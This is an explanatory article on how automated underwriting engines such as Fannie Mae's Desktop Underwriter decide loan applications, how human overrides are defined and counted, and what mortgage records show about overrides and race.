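# Automated underwriting verdicts and human overrides in mortgage and consumer lending

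## How a loan application is decided, and what counts as an override

Automated underwriting is the use of software to assess loan applications. A lender enters facts about the borrower, the loan and any property that secures it, and the software (an automated underwriting system, or engine) returns a verdict: approve, decline, or refer to a person. The statistical scoring behind this software dates from the 1940s or before, according to *Credit Scoring Models*, a 1997 bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) to national banks. By the 1990s banks were using scoring for credit cards, instalment loans, mortgages and small business credit.

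People at the lender can usually depart from the engine's verdict, and a final decision that differs from it is an override. Sometimes the person overriding knows something the software does not take into account, and sometimes they are mistaken, are prejudiced, or stand to gain from closing the loan. These cases are hard to tell apart, partly because people use "override" for several different things.

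### From enquiry to decision

At least two people and one piece of software normally handle a US mortgage application. *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending* (Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo, 2024) describes the usual process. The borrower contacts a lender, or a broker who works with several lenders. A loan officer or, increasingly, an online form works out what the borrower needs, suggests a loan programme and quickly checks the borrower's credit score and stated income and savings. People with a low score or too little money for a down payment may drop out at this stage, sometimes because the loan officer discourages them. They never file an application, so no count of overrides includes them.

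The borrower then submits a formal application with pay stubs, tax returns and account statements. The loan officer helps the borrower find the right documents and fill in the form correctly. The lender runs the data through an automated underwriting engine. For most government-backed loans, this is Fannie Mae's Desktop Underwriter, Freddie Mac's Loan Product Advisor or the Federal Housing Administration's TOTAL scorecard. The documents go to a separate department, where an underwriter makes the final decision. The engine's verdict does not bind the underwriter, who also weighs the lender's own requirements and the results of checks on the borrower's income, assets and job.

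The phrase "loan officer override" is often wrong for US mortgages. The loan officer deals with the borrower, but an underwriter, who may never have spoken to the borrower, decides for the lender whether to depart from the automated verdict. Some banks give both jobs to one employee, and the phrase is accurate there.

The loan officer still has influence through the file, including which documents go in, which gaps are explained, and how hard staff pursue a missing pay stub. The OCC warned in 1997 that a bank can discriminate even when the score alone settles the decision, if staff help some applicants improve their qualifications and not others, or if they interpret credit information subjectively before entering it. Neither practice would show up as an override, because the engine's verdict and the final decision would agree.

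Card lending is quicker. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), another bank supervisor, describes it in *Underwriting and Loan Approval Process* (2024), a chapter of its examiners' manual for credit cards whose text dates from March 2007. Some banks set ranges within which the system approves or declines applications automatically, so many are decided without human review. Staff review those that fall outside the ranges.

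### Scores, cutoffs, bands and verdicts

A score is a number that ranks applicants by risk. In a simple application scorecard, the lender adds up points for things like income, years in the job, and whether the applicant owns or rents a home. The ranking doesn't give the share of borrowers at a particular score who will fail to repay, so the lender has to work that out from its own records, and the share changes over time. In an OCC example, a score of 200 corresponds to 60 good accounts for each bad one when the model is new, but later to only 30. Higher scores still mean safer borrowers, but the lender is now taking on about twice as many bad accounts at that score as it had planned for.

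The lender chooses the cutoff, the score below which it does not normally lend, based on how much loss it will accept in return for more business. Some lenders instead use a review band, a middle range of scores, and send applications that fall within it to an analyst. The OCC mentions banks whose review band runs from 190 to 210.

The engine produces a verdict by combining the score with the other factors in its rules. The FDIC gives the example of a bankruptcy on the credit report, which can count against an applicant separately from the score. Mortgage engines also check whether the loan is eligible for the programme, and Bhutta and colleagues describe the recommendation as two indicators, one for risk and one for eligibility. A borrower with an excellent credit record can therefore get an unfavourable verdict because the loan is too large.

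Review bands and "refer" verdicts make overrides harder to count, because the engine has passed these applicants to a person rather than declined them. The FDIC still uses the term override when a lender refers an applicant who fell short of automatic approval to manual review and then approves the loan. Bhutta and colleagues likewise treat any application that does not get "accept/eligible" or its equivalent as an engine denial. Both conventions therefore count some approvals as overrides even though the lender's own procedure provided for them.

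According to the OCC, banks with review bands commonly left everyone inside the band out of the override count. The OCC thought this inappropriate and told them to measure from the top of the band. If 100 applicants fall inside the band and analysts approve half of them, the OCC's method counts 50 low-side overrides that the banks' method leaves out.

### Overrides, overlays and exceptions

A lender makes a low-side override when it approves an application that the engine would decline, and a high-side override when it refuses one that the engine would approve. Bhutta and colleagues give an ordinary example of each. An underwriter may overlook a blemish in someone's credit history because the applicant has a good explanation for it. Or a lender may refuse a loan that the engine approved because nobody could verify the borrower's income or because the appraiser valued the house at less than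 expected.

The OCC sorts lenders' reasons for overriding a verdict into three kinds. Informational overrides are based on facts outside the model, such as large deposits at the same bank. Intuitive overrides are based on "gut feeling". Policy overrides follow special rules that management sets for certain kinds of application, and the employee who applies the rule may have no choice.

In mortgage lending, such a rule is usually an overlay, a requirement stricter than the engine's that applies to every applicant. A lender might refuse everyone with a credit score under 640 even though the engine approves some of them. Lenders impose overlays even on loans that the government nominally guarantees, because they fear litigation or having to take back a bad loan. A refusal under an overlay is a high-side override by the definition above, and it looks the same in the data as a refusal by an underwriter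 who disliked the applicant.

A policy exception is a departure from the lender's own policy. The FDIC applies the term to approved loans that break the bank's lending policies or underwriting guidelines. Since the engine's standard and the lender's policy can differ, a loan can be an exception without being an override, or the reverse. Four invented applications to the lender with the 640 floor show when each term applies.

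| Engine's verdict | What the lender does | Override? | Policy exception? | Discretion? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve, score 620 | Declines because of the floor | High-side | No | No |
| Approve, score 620 | Waives the floor and approves | No | Yes | Yes |
| Refer, score 660 | Accepts an explanation for late payments and approves, as its manual rules allow | Low-side | No | Yes |
| Approve, score 700 | Declines after a low appraisal | High-side | No | Little or none |

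In the second row, an employee used discretion, but the override count does not include it. In the last row, if the lender had rerun the application with the appraiser's figure, the engine might have returned a different verdict, leaving no override to count. Some apparent disagreements between people and software arise only because the facts changed between the start and end of the process.

### Three rates from the same thousand applications

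Suppose a lender receives 1,000 applications. The engine approves 700 and declines 300. Staff decline 35 of the 700 and approve 30 of the 300, so the lender ends up approving 665 + 30 = 695. The FDIC and the OCC define the high-side and low-side rates in the same way, and the FDIC adds an overall rate:

- High-side rate = refusals above the cutoff ÷ all applicants above the cutoff = 35 ÷ 700 = 5%
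- Low-side rate = approvals below the cutoff ÷ all applicants below the cutoff = 30 ÷ 300 = 10%
- Overall rate = all overrides ÷ all applicants = 65 ÷ 1,000 = 6.5%

Dividing the 30 low-side overrides by the 695 approvals gives 4.3%. An investor can use this figure to see what share of approved loans the engine had declined. The 10% rate is the right measure of how readily staff reverse a decline. The OCC noted in 1997 that definitions of the rates varied even where vendors agreed on what an override was, so an "override rate of 4%" on its own could mean several things.

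The overall rate also changes with the mix of applicants, which is a further weakness. If the same staff, with the same habits (5% and 10%), handle a weaker pool in which the engine approves 400 applications and declines 600, they make 20 high-side and 60 low-side overrides. The overall rate rises from 6.5% to 8%, and low-side overrides rise from 4.3% of approvals to 13.6% (60 out of 440), though the staff are no more lenient. The two separate rates stay at 5% and 10%. Lenders and supervisors who set limits on overrides have to decide which of these numbers the limit applies to.

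### Information, or bias and error

The case for letting people override an engine begins with the difference between hard and soft information. Hard information can be recorded as numbers and checked by others, such as a credit score, a bank balance, or debt payments as a share of income. Soft information is a person's judgement or knowledge that is difficult to record, such as a sense that a borrower's bad year was a one-off. An engine works on hard information, so a person who also has soft information might make better decisions than the engine alone. But an override can also be based on hard information that the model doesn't use, such as the large deposits in the OCC's example.

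The rival account is that discretion lets improper factors affect credit decisions. An underwriter may be prejudiced, a loan officer whose pay depends on closed loans has a reason to make a weak file look stronger, and people who read files all day make mistakes.

Bhutta and colleagues put much of this into two equations. The engine's denial verdict is

D(engine) = g(X, u)

where X stands for the risk factors that researchers can observe in US mortgage application records, such as credit score, and u for factors that the engine uses but that the records leave out, such as savings in reserve. The decision of lender *i* is

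D(lender) = hᵢ(X*, u, w, r) + e

Each difference between the two lines is a possible source of overrides. The lender's function h may be stricter than g, as it is with an overlay. X* is X after the lender has checked the facts. The term w covers risk factors that the engine ignores, including any useful soft information. The term r is race or ethnicity, which neither the engine nor the lender may legally use, and e is human error. Self-interest has no separate term, but it could work through w or through how a file is put together. An override alone does not show which term was responsible.

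US law distinguishes two kinds of lending discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of race or another protected trait, whether the lender dislikes a group or uses race to guess at risk. Disparate impact means applying a neutral rule that burdens one group more without sufficient business need. Under the OCC's 1997 description, a variable in a scoring system counts as disparate impact only if it is neutral on its face, applies evenly, disproportionately harms a protected group, and either lacks a business justification or could be replaced by a comparably predictive variable that does less harm.

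Individual discretion mainly raises the question of disparate treatment. The OCC therefore told examiners to look hard at overrides, for instance by comparing white applicants whom a bank had approved by override with minority applicants who had similar scores and were refused. Overlays mainly raise the question of disparate impact. Bhutta and colleagues point out that a lender can apply a strict overlay without regard to race and still turn away more minority applicants, and that such strictness may be hard to justify in full when the government carries most of the credit risk. They also note that a lender could defend an overlay as a business necessity if it reduced defaults.

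The law on disparate impact is changing. In April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau finalised a rule under which it will no longer use disparate impact to enforce the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which covers all kinds of lending (Bloomberg Government, *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB's Final Rule*, 2026). The rule took effect in July. On 29 October the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued in federal court to undo it, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), a press release from a group representing them. Mortgages are also covered by the Fair Housing Act, under which the Supreme Court upheld disparate-impact claims in 2015. The federal housing department has proposed withdrawing its own disparate-impact regulations (NCSHA, *HUD Proposes Rescission of Disparate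 Impact Rule*), but this would leave the Court's ruling in place.

### The outcomes nobody sees

A lender can use repayment to judge only some overrides, because it directly observes repayment only on the loans it makes. In the example of 1,000 applications, the lender will eventually have repayment records for 695: the 665 that the engine and the staff both approved, and the 30 low-side overrides. It will have none for the 270 that both turned down or the 35 high-side overrides, unless some of those applicants borrow elsewhere and the lender can trace what happened.

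A lender can check a low-side override, but only after a delay. The OCC estimated that the quality of new borrowers might not become apparent for 18 to 24 months. Suppose the engine declines 300 applicants, staff approve 30 of them anyway, and only one of the 30 defaults, when the engine's 10% risk estimate implied three. The staff may have spotted something, but with only 30 loans, a result at least that good would occur by chance nearly one time in five. The engine may also have been too harsh on all 300, in which case staff could have done just as well by choosing 30 at random. The lender would need the repayment records of the other 270 to settle the matter, and those records do not exist.

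High-side overrides, in which staff reject applicants the system would approve, are harder to evaluate. The loan book would look the same whether staff were right or wrong about all 35. An auditor can later find the file of a bad loan that an underwriter approved, but repayment data won't show that a rejected applicant would have repaid. Anyone who judges overrides by defaults alone will therefore miss these mistaken rejections.

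The same gap affects the engines, since the people who build them also learn mostly from loans that lenders made. The usual correction is reject inference, which the FDIC's *Scoring and Modeling* (2024), the next chapter of the credit card manual, explains. The modeller takes a sample, normally at least 1,000 good accounts, 1,000 bad ones and about 750 rejected applicants, and makes assumptions about how the rejected applicants would have repaid, because lending to them to find out would cost too much. The result depends on how good those assumptions are, and overrides can make it worse. If staff choose well when they approve a few applicants below the cutoff, those applicants' good repayment record will make low scores look safer than they are for everybody else.

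## What an underwriting engine returns and what the lender must do with it

The main US mortgage engines belong to the institutions that carry the credit risk, and lenders use them. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-sponsored companies, buy home loans from lenders, bundle them into securities and guarantee the investors against default. The Federal Housing Administration (FHA) insures lenders against losses, mostly on loans with small down payments. A favourable verdict from one of their engines is therefore close to a conditional promise that the institution will bear the loss if the borrower defaults. A lender that approves a loan against the verdict gives up part of that protection.

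### Three engines

Until the mid-1990s, underwriters checked each mortgage file against a printed guide, which mostly set a separate limit for each risk factor. Freddie Mac and Fannie Mae had repayment records on millions of loans, from which they could estimate how the factors worked together. In 1995 Freddie Mac released Loan Prospector, now Loan Product Advisor, and Fannie Mae released Desktop Underwriter (DU). The FHA's TOTAL followed in 2004. It is only a scorecard, so lenders reach it through DU, Loan Product Advisor or another system, which returns TOTAL's rating along with its own check of FHA rules.

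The lender makes the final decision. Under Fannie Mae's *Selling Guide*, its rule book for lenders, the lender may assess the risk with DU or by manual underwriting, in which a person applies written rules.

### From application to verdict

DU evaluates the borrower's credit report and facts about the loan and the property, all listed in Fannie Mae's *Risk Factors Evaluated by DU* (2025). The credit factors are the length of the borrower's history, late payments, instalment loans, the share of card limits in use, foreclosures and other public records, debts in collection, and recent applications for credit. A payment 30 days late last month counts for more than one from several years ago, and medical debts in collection do not count.

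The other factors include:

- the loan as a share of the home's value (loan-to-value ratio)
- the savings left after closing, measured in monthly payments (reserves)
- monthly debt payments as a share of income (debt-to-income ratio)
- the loan's purpose, length and type of interest rate
- the type of property, and whether the borrower will live there

The list does not include a credit score. A score such as FICO summarizes the credit report, and DU uses the report itself. The score still affects what Fannie Mae charges for the loan, and until November 2025 Fannie Mae also required a minimum score.

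Some information can only help the borrower. If a lender supplies 12 months of bank statement data, DU may use a record of steady rent payments or healthy cash flow to improve its assessment.

A statistical default model combines factors like these into one estimate of risk. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac keep their formulas to themselves, but a simple model of the usual kind, a logistic regression, shows the principle. The weights here are invented:

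z = −4.2 + 0.03 × (loan-to-value − 80) + 0.04 × (debt-to-income − 36) + 0.5 × (1 if there is a recent late payment, otherwise 0) − 0.1 × (months of reserves)

probability of default = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z))

A buyer borrows 95% of a home's value, owes 44% of her income in monthly debt payments, paid a card bill late four months ago and will have two months of reserves. Her z is −4.2 + 0.45 + 0.32 + 0.5 − 0.2 = −3.13, and her estimated chance of default is 4.2%. If the highest acceptable risk is 4.4%, she passes. With a debt-to-income ratio of 46%, her risk would be 4.5% and she would fail. If she also put 10% down and nothing else changed, her risk would be 3.9% and she would pass. Fannie Mae describes similar offsets in DU, where a low loan-to-value ratio or high reserves can make up for other risks.

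The engine separately checks the loan against the programme's rules, such as the maximum loan size. The two checks overlap a little. According to Fannie Mae's *Approve/Ineligible Recommendations* (2023), a loan can meet every stated requirement and still be ineligible because its combination of features falls outside the company's "current acquisition preferences and constraints". Lenders cannot look up that limit beforehand, so they have to submit the loan to find out whether it is eligible.

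### The four mortgage verdicts

A DU verdict covers both whether the risk is acceptable and whether Fannie Mae will buy the loan on DU's terms. Loan Product Advisor reports these separately, as a risk class and a purchase eligibility. TOTAL rates only the risk, and the system that hosts it adds the eligibility check.

| Desktop Underwriter | Risk acceptable? | Eligible? | Nearest result in Loan Product Advisor | Nearest result for an FHA loan |
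|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve/Eligible | Yes | Yes | Accept, eligible | Accept, and the loan meets FHA rules |
| Approve/Ineligible | Yes | No | Accept, ineligible | Accept, but the loan breaks a rule |
| Refer with Caution | No | Not as a DU loan | Caution | Refer |
| Out of Scope | Not assessed | Not assessed | No completed assessment | No rating |

When the engine returns Approve/Eligible, the lender may approve the loan after meeting the engine's conditions. Fannie Mae does not require it to lend, so it may also decline the loan, including under its own stricter rules, called overlays.

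An Approve/Ineligible verdict often has little to do with the borrower. For example, DU returns Ineligible for a condominium when Fannie Mae's database marks the building as "Unavailable", according to Fannie Mae's *Desktop Underwriter General Frequently Asked Questions* (2025). Since September 2026, an appraisal that gives the house the worst condition rating has also triggered the verdict. The lender should first check its data and see whether a change, such as a larger down payment or extra income that the borrower can document, would fix the problem, and then resubmit the loan. If the verdict stands, the lender may underwrite the loan manually, and it must consider whether the cause of the ineligibility adds to the credit risk.

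Refer with Caution means the risk is too high for Desktop Underwriter (DU) to approve, but the lender doesn't have to decline the loan. Fannie Mae's *Refer with Caution* (2015) directs the lender to look for errors in the credit report, information missing from the submission, and extenuating circumstances behind serious credit problems. After correcting and resubmitting the loan file, the lender may underwrite manually if the loan programme allows it.

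Fannie Mae's manual underwriting rules normally cap the debt-to-income ratio at 36%, or 45% for borrowers with better scores and more reserves, whereas DU can approve ratios up to 50%. Many applicants whom DU refers therefore cannot be approved manually either, and a lender that still wanted to make the loan would have to keep it or find another buyer. A low-side override on a loan for sale to Fannie Mae must meet the manual rules, which are stricter than DU's on some points, and the underwriter's opinion that the borrower is sound is not enough.

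Out of Scope means that DU cannot assess the product, mortgage or borrower, so the lender has no engine verdict to override. The rule on *Out of Scope Recommendations* requires manual underwriting.

The FHA does not let a lender reject an applicant solely because TOTAL returned Refer, its unfavourable rating. An underwriter must assess the file by hand. The manual limits are normally 31% of income for housing costs and 43% for all debts, but they can rise to as much as 40% and 50% if the borrower has enough other strengths, such as reserves.

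### What a findings report contains

The engine returns its verdict in a findings report. Fannie Mae's *New DU Underwriting Findings Report Options* (2026) describes a new layout that lenders have had since June 2026. The report opens with a summary of the verdict and the key dates by which the loan must close, followed by the status of any relief from buy-back claims, a short list of priority actions, and the detailed messages. The short list is incomplete, so the lender must still satisfy every requirement in the detailed messages.

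Most of the messages are conditions the lender must meet, such as verifying a stated amount of savings or obtaining a pay stub. Fannie Mae's *DU Underwriting Findings Report* (2022) warns that the documents DU requires may not be adequate for every borrower, so a careful lender may need to collect more.

Red-flag messages point to possible inconsistencies. They do not change the verdict, and their absence does not mean that Fannie Mae accepts the data. Fannie Mae's *DU Version 12.1 September Update* (2026) limited the red-flag section to who will live in the house and whether the property is sound collateral. One new message appears when outside data and the borrower's history as a landlord suggest that a house presented as the borrower's home is really an investment. Another appears when an appraisal looks too high. An underwriter who declines the loan after following up one of these messages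 has made a high-side override, even though the same software produced the message.

Fannie Mae's Desktop Underwriter (DU) report includes a warning about excessive resubmissions, which alerts lenders that somebody may be manipulating the data. A loan officer who is paid on closed loans can keep changing the income or the debts until DU approves the loan, and no override would appear in the records.

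### When the lender must run the application again

DU's verdict applies only to the data the lender submits, and those data must match the loan at closing. Fannie Mae's *Accuracy of DU Data, DU Tolerances, and Errors in the Credit Report* (2019) sets out how much the data may change before the lender has to resubmit.

In Fannie Mae's examples, the lender must resubmit the loan if the debt-to-income ratio crosses 45% or rises by three percentage points or more. Increases from 35% to 40%, from 44% to 46%, and from 46% to 50% require resubmission, but an increase from 46% to 48% does not.

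Reserves may fall to 90% of the amount required in the findings report. On a refinancing, the loan may grow by up to $500 or 1%, whichever is less, or shrink by up to 5%, provided the change doesn't alter the mortgage insurance, the price or the loan's eligibility. So a $100,000 loan on a $120,000 house can rise to $100,500. A $108,000 loan on the same house cannot rise, because it is already at 90% of the value and any increase would change the mortgage insurance.

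If the printed credit report shows a foreclosure that the findings report does not mention, the lender must make sure the risk analysis includes it, and Fannie Mae requires the lender not to rely on an approval alone. False entries in the credit report can also produce a Refer with Caution. The underwriter should then have the credit bureau correct the record before resubmitting the loan, or may underwrite it manually if there isn't time.

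The override count therefore depends on which verdict the final decision is compared with. A file may go through DU five times, and using the first verdict gives more overrides than using the last.

### Why lenders follow the verdict

A lender that sells a loan to Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac promises in the contract that the loan meets the buyer's rules. These promises are called representations and warranties. If the buyer later finds that one was false, it can require the lender to buy the loan back. The buyer is most likely to look closely after the borrower defaults.

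An Approve/Eligible loan gets a limited waiver of the promises about eligibility and underwriting. Fannie Mae does not extend the waiver to Approve/Ineligible loans, even though DU has found their risk acceptable, or to manually underwritten loans. Lenders can also get relief on particular facts. If DU confirms a borrower's income from an electronic source, the lender is no longer responsible for the accuracy of that income. To keep the relief on employment, the lender must close the loan within ten business days of the date on the verification report.

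In November 2025, Fannie Mae's *Selling Guide Announcement (SEL-2025-09)* (2025) added relief for certain undisclosed non-mortgage debts that surface after closing. Fannie Mae reports on its DU page, *The mortgage industry's leading underwriting system*, that loans with at least one electronic check are 33% less likely to have defects. Some of that gap may come from differences between borrowers, since an employee on a steady salary is easier to check electronically than someone with several small businesses.

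Suppose a lender earns $3,000 by selling a loan and would lose $90,000 by buying it back after a default. A 3.3% chance of a buy-back is enough to cancel the gain. The lender may therefore refuse a referred applicant even when its underwriter is quite sure the applicant is a good risk, because it would keep a liability that it sheds on loans the engine approves. Low-side overrides should be rarer than underwriters' opinions of borrowers alone would suggest. The effect weakens with time, because a good payment record over the first three years also releases the lender from many of its promises, however it underwrote the loan.

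A lender that declines a loan the engine approved loses only that business. If it makes the loan, it may still have to buy it back, because the waiver doesn't cover fraud, legal defects or wrong data. Lenders therefore have a reason to be stricter than the engine.

### When the FHA requires a downgrade

For FHA loans, a person must sometimes depart from the verdict. The lender has to downgrade an Accept to a Refer, and then underwrite by hand, in cases that the FHA's handbook for lenders sets out. They include:

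- disputed accounts with a bad payment record that total $1,000 or more, leaving out medical debts
- a bankruptcy discharge in the past two years
- a foreclosure, or a sale or handover of the home to avoid one, in the past three years
- several recent late payments on a mortgage, or one that was more than 90 days late
- a mortgage that the borrower did not disclose
- a fall of more than 20% in business income
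- any information that TOTAL cannot evaluate and that affects whether the FHA can insure the loan

Some of these rules cover facts that the scorecard can miss or that appear only in the documents. For example, a disputed account may look less damaging in the credit data than it will if the borrower loses the dispute.

From 2013 to 2016 the FHA also required a manual review of borrowers with credit scores below 620 and debt-to-income ratios above 43%, even when TOTAL accepted them. Dropping the rule gave economists a way to measure the review's effects.

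Even after a compulsory downgrade, the underwriter may approve the loan. If the underwriter declines it, a record that holds only the original Accept and the final refusal will show a high-side override, but it won't separate the FHA's part in the decision from the underwriter's.

### Consumer credit: the lender's own cutoffs

A bank that issues credit cards or personal loans usually keeps much of the risk and writes its own rules. It buys or builds a scorecard and sets the cutoffs, and the system returns approve, review or decline. When the bank keeps the loans, it doesn't have to meet an outside buyer's eligibility test and has no buy-back waiver to lose.

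The bank can work out a cutoff from G, what it earns on a good loan, and L, what it loses on a bad one. It breaks even when it makes L ÷ G good loans for each bad one. Suppose a $10,000 personal loan earns $500 if the borrower repays and loses $6,000 if not. The bank then needs 12 good loans for each bad one to break even. It might approve automatically at 16 to 1 or better, decline below 9 to 1, and send everything in between to an analyst.

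A loan with 16 to 1 odds of repayment has an expected profit of $118, and one with 9 to 1 odds has an expected loss of $150. Between those odds, the expected profit or loss is small enough that a modest piece of extra information can change which decision is right. Well outside that band, an analyst would need much stronger information to change it. This is the argument for reviewing only the applications in the band, but it depends on the odds being accurate, and they drift.

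The bank also decides what an analyst may do with a reviewed case and how many automatic declines staff may reverse. A mortgage underwriter who approves a referred loan for sale to Fannie Mae has to satisfy Fannie Mae's written rules, while a card analyst who reverses a decline has to satisfy only the bank's policy and, later, the bank's supervisors.

### One applicant, two engines

The buyer from the default model wants a $285,000 loan on a $300,000 house. Her income is $6,500 a month, the housing payment would be $2,275 and her other debts cost $585, so her debt-to-income ratio is 2,860 ÷ 6,500 = 44%. The loan officer submits the application to DU, which in this example uses the invented formula and the 4.4% limit, and it returns Approve/Eligible. Under the findings report, the lender must obtain pay stubs, proof of her savings and an appraisal.

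While checking the borrower's bank statements, the underwriter finds a $130 monthly payment on a car loan that the borrower had not listed. Her debt-to-income ratio rises to 2,990 ÷ 6,500 = 46%, which is above 45%, so the lender must resubmit the loan. The engine now estimates the risk at 4.5% and returns Refer with Caution. The lender can't approve the loan through manual underwriting, because 46% is above that limit too. It also can't close on the old verdict and rely on the relief for undisclosed debts, because the underwriter knows about this one.

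The loan officer then learns that the borrower has worked weekends for two years and earns $300 a month from it. With documents to prove this, her monthly income is $6,800, the ratio goes back to 44%, a third submission returns Approve/Eligible, and the lender approves the loan. The approval matches the final verdict, so it is not an override, although the loan would have failed without one employee's check and another's question. With a less diligent loan officer, the borrower would have been refused, also without an override.

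A month later she asks her bank for the $10,000 personal loan to buy furniture. The bank's scorecard puts her at 13 to 1, inside the review band. The bank doesn't ask for the documents a findings report would require. An analyst considers the new mortgage, the car loan and her nine years as a customer, and approves the loan. Under the OCC's method, which measures from the top of the band, this is a low-side override, though the bank might well call it an ordinary review.

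### Changes since November 2025

The engines' standards change, and recent changes affect what counts as an override. For years DU would not return an Approve/Eligible verdict on an ordinary loan to a borrower with a credit score below 620, or to co-borrowers whose scores averaged below that. Fannie Mae removed the floor for applications created on or after 16 November 2025. *Fannie Mae updates Selling Guide, removes minimum credit score* (2025), a summary by the law firm Orrick, explains that DU now relies on its own analysis of the risk factors. Freddie Mac had already made a similar change, according to National Mortgage Professional's *Fannie Mae Ending Its Hard 620 Score Cutoff*. Minimum scores still apply to manual underwriting.

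A lender that has always refused borrowers with credit scores below 620 can begin making high-side overrides without changing its policy. Until November 2025, its refusal of an applicant at 610 agreed with DU. If DU now approves that applicant, the same refusal is a high-side override.

In June 2026 Fannie Mae then tightened DU's minimum credit-risk standard and expected a "moderate reduction" in Approve/Eligible verdicts (*DU Version 12.1 June Update*, 2026). The new standard applied only to applications created from 27 June, so two identical borrowers who applied a day apart could get different verdicts. Tightening can instead lower the override rate. The earlier lender's staff declined 35 of the 700 applicants that the engine approved, a high-side rate of 5%. If a stricter version refers 20 of those 35 and nobody else, the rate drops to 15 ÷ 680 = 2.2%, even though the same staff make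 the same decisions about the same applicants.

Lenders also have a choice of credit score. VantageScore 4.0, a rival to the older FICO scores known as Classic FICO, became available to a limited group of lenders in April 2026. Fannie Mae opened it to all lenders on 9 September (*VantageScore 4.0 Broad Lender Availability*, 2026). Freddie Mac did the same that day, according to Informative Research's *Fitch Seeks Feedback on Rating Loans With Alternative Scores*. A lender must use the same scoring model for every borrower on a loan. In November Fannie Mae extended the choice to manually underwritten loans.

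Lenders have adopted VantageScore quickly. Fannie Mae's *Credit Score Models and Reports Initiative* reports that it was used on 37% of the conventional applications (those without government insurance) that lenders created in DU in September. A newer FICO model, 10T, is not yet available for loans sold to Fannie Mae. Since DU's published risk factors do not include a credit score, the choice of score should affect loan pricing and manual underwriting more than DU's risk assessment.

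The FHA differs because TOTAL does use a credit score. HUD, the department that runs the FHA, announced in April 2026 that it would permit VantageScore 4.0 and FICO 10T. DU is scheduled to adopt the FHA's new credit-score requirements on 11 December 2026.

Lenders must still order credit reports from all three national bureaus. The Federal Housing Finance Agency, which regulates Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, planned to allow two and expected the switch in late 2025 (FHFA, 2024). In July 2025, however, the agency kept the three-bureau requirement when it announced the VantageScore option, according to Freddie Mac's *Credit Score Models and Reports Initiative*.

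The idea of a two-bureau rule came back this autumn, when Sexton (2026), in *FHFA's Pulte expected to announce move to bi-merge credit checks*, reported that the agency's director, Bill Pulte, would announce one at an industry conference in October. He withdrew from the event, according to Baynes (2026), in *Pulte bows out of hotly anticipated MBA Annual appearance*, and in late November Fannie Mae was still requiring reports from all three bureaus. Under a two-bureau rule, an underwriting engine would not receive a late payment that only the third bureau had recorded. An underwriter who learned of it some other way would have a new reason to depart from the engine's verdict.

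## Mortgage application records: how often lenders depart from the engine, and whether race explains it

Since 2018, the lenders that make most US mortgages have had to report the engine's verdict on each application alongside their own decision, under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act (HMDA) of 1975. They now also report each applicant's credit score, debt-to-income ratio and loan-to-value ratio. The public files omit the credit score, but economists at federal agencies can see it. Bhutta and colleagues, who work in the Federal Reserve system, used the confidential records for 2018 and 2019 to compare the engine's verdicts with the lenders' decisions on nearly nine million applications. The final version of their study appeared in the *Journal of Finance* in 2025.

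They began with 14.9 million applications to buy or refinance a home that the borrower would live in, excluding those the borrower withdrew or never finished. They kept only 30-year fixed-rate loans that Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac, the FHA or the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) could back. Then they dropped applications without a usable credit score and those that had not gone through Desktop Underwriter, Loan Product Advisor or TOTAL, which left 8,975,213 applications.

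### How often, and in which direction

The lender's decision differed from the engine's verdict on 9% of these applications. The main results do not split that figure by direction, but the split can be calculated from an appendix table. Lenders declined 6.9% of the 8.37 million applications that the engines accepted, which makes about 578,000 high-side overrides. They approved 39.6% of the 572,000 that the engines did not accept, which makes about 227,000 low-side overrides.

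When lenders departed from the engine, they were usually stricter. High-side overrides outnumbered low-side ones by about five to two, and 63% of the applications that lenders declined had a favourable verdict from the engine. The buy-back rules give lenders a reason to be stricter.

The low-side rate, two in five, is harder to reconcile with those rules. It is high partly because the 572,000 include sound borrowers whose loans broke a programme rule. The sample also omits people who withdrew after a bad verdict, and those who stayed probably had better prospects. Some lenders may have kept the loans themselves. Low-side overrides came to only 2.8% of the loans that lenders approved.

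The rates differ by race. The first three rows of the table below are published figures. The last two are estimates calculated from the published averages, gaps and group sizes, and the low-side estimates could be off by a percentage point or two.

| | White | Black | Hispanic | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engine did not accept | 5% | 14% | 7% | 5% |
| Lender declined | 8% | 18% | 11% | 10% |
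| Lender and engine disagreed | 8% | 15% | 10% | 8% |
| High-side rate (estimate) | 5.6% | 10.6% | 7.2% | 6.4% |
| Low-side rate (estimate) | 43% | 40% | 38% | 31% |

Lenders disagreed with the engine nearly twice as often about Black applicants as about White ones, partly because Black applicants received more unfavourable verdicts, which lenders overturn far more often than favourable ones. If lenders had overridden Black applicants' verdicts at the White rates, they would still have disagreed with the engine about them roughly 11% of the time. The other four percentage points came from lenders declining engine-approved Black applicants almost twice as often as engine-approved White applicants.

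### From nine points to two

Lenders might have departed from the engine's verdicts because of race or for lawful reasons, such as overlays, facts that changed when staff checked them, or information that the records lack.

Bhutta and colleagues define disparate treatment by asking whether a lender would have declined fewer Black applicants had it believed they were White but seen the same scores, savings and paperwork. Nobody can test this directly, so they use regression to compare applicants whose records match, adding the matching factors in stages. The figures below are gaps with White applicants in percentage points.

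| | Black | Hispanic | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lender's denials, no controls | 9.1 | 2.9 | 1.2 |
| Adding the engine's verdict | 4.3 | 1.9 | 2.1 |
| Adding score, debts, loan-to-value, income, place and lender | 2.0 | 0.9 | 1.4 |
| Engine's own denials, with the same controls except its verdict | 1.5 | 0.0 | 0.2 |

The engine's verdict accounts for about half of the Black–White gap in denial rates. Controlling for the verdict widens the Asian–White gap, because the engines give Asian applicants slightly more favorable verdicts than White applicants, while lenders deny Asian applicants more often.

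The verdict leaves so much unexplained partly because it is a yes or a no. An applicant who barely passed and one who passed easily both show up as "accept", but a lender with an overlay, such as a minimum credit score of 640, will turn away only the first. Black applicants had an average score of 685, against 726 for White applicants, so they were more likely to be affected by such rules.

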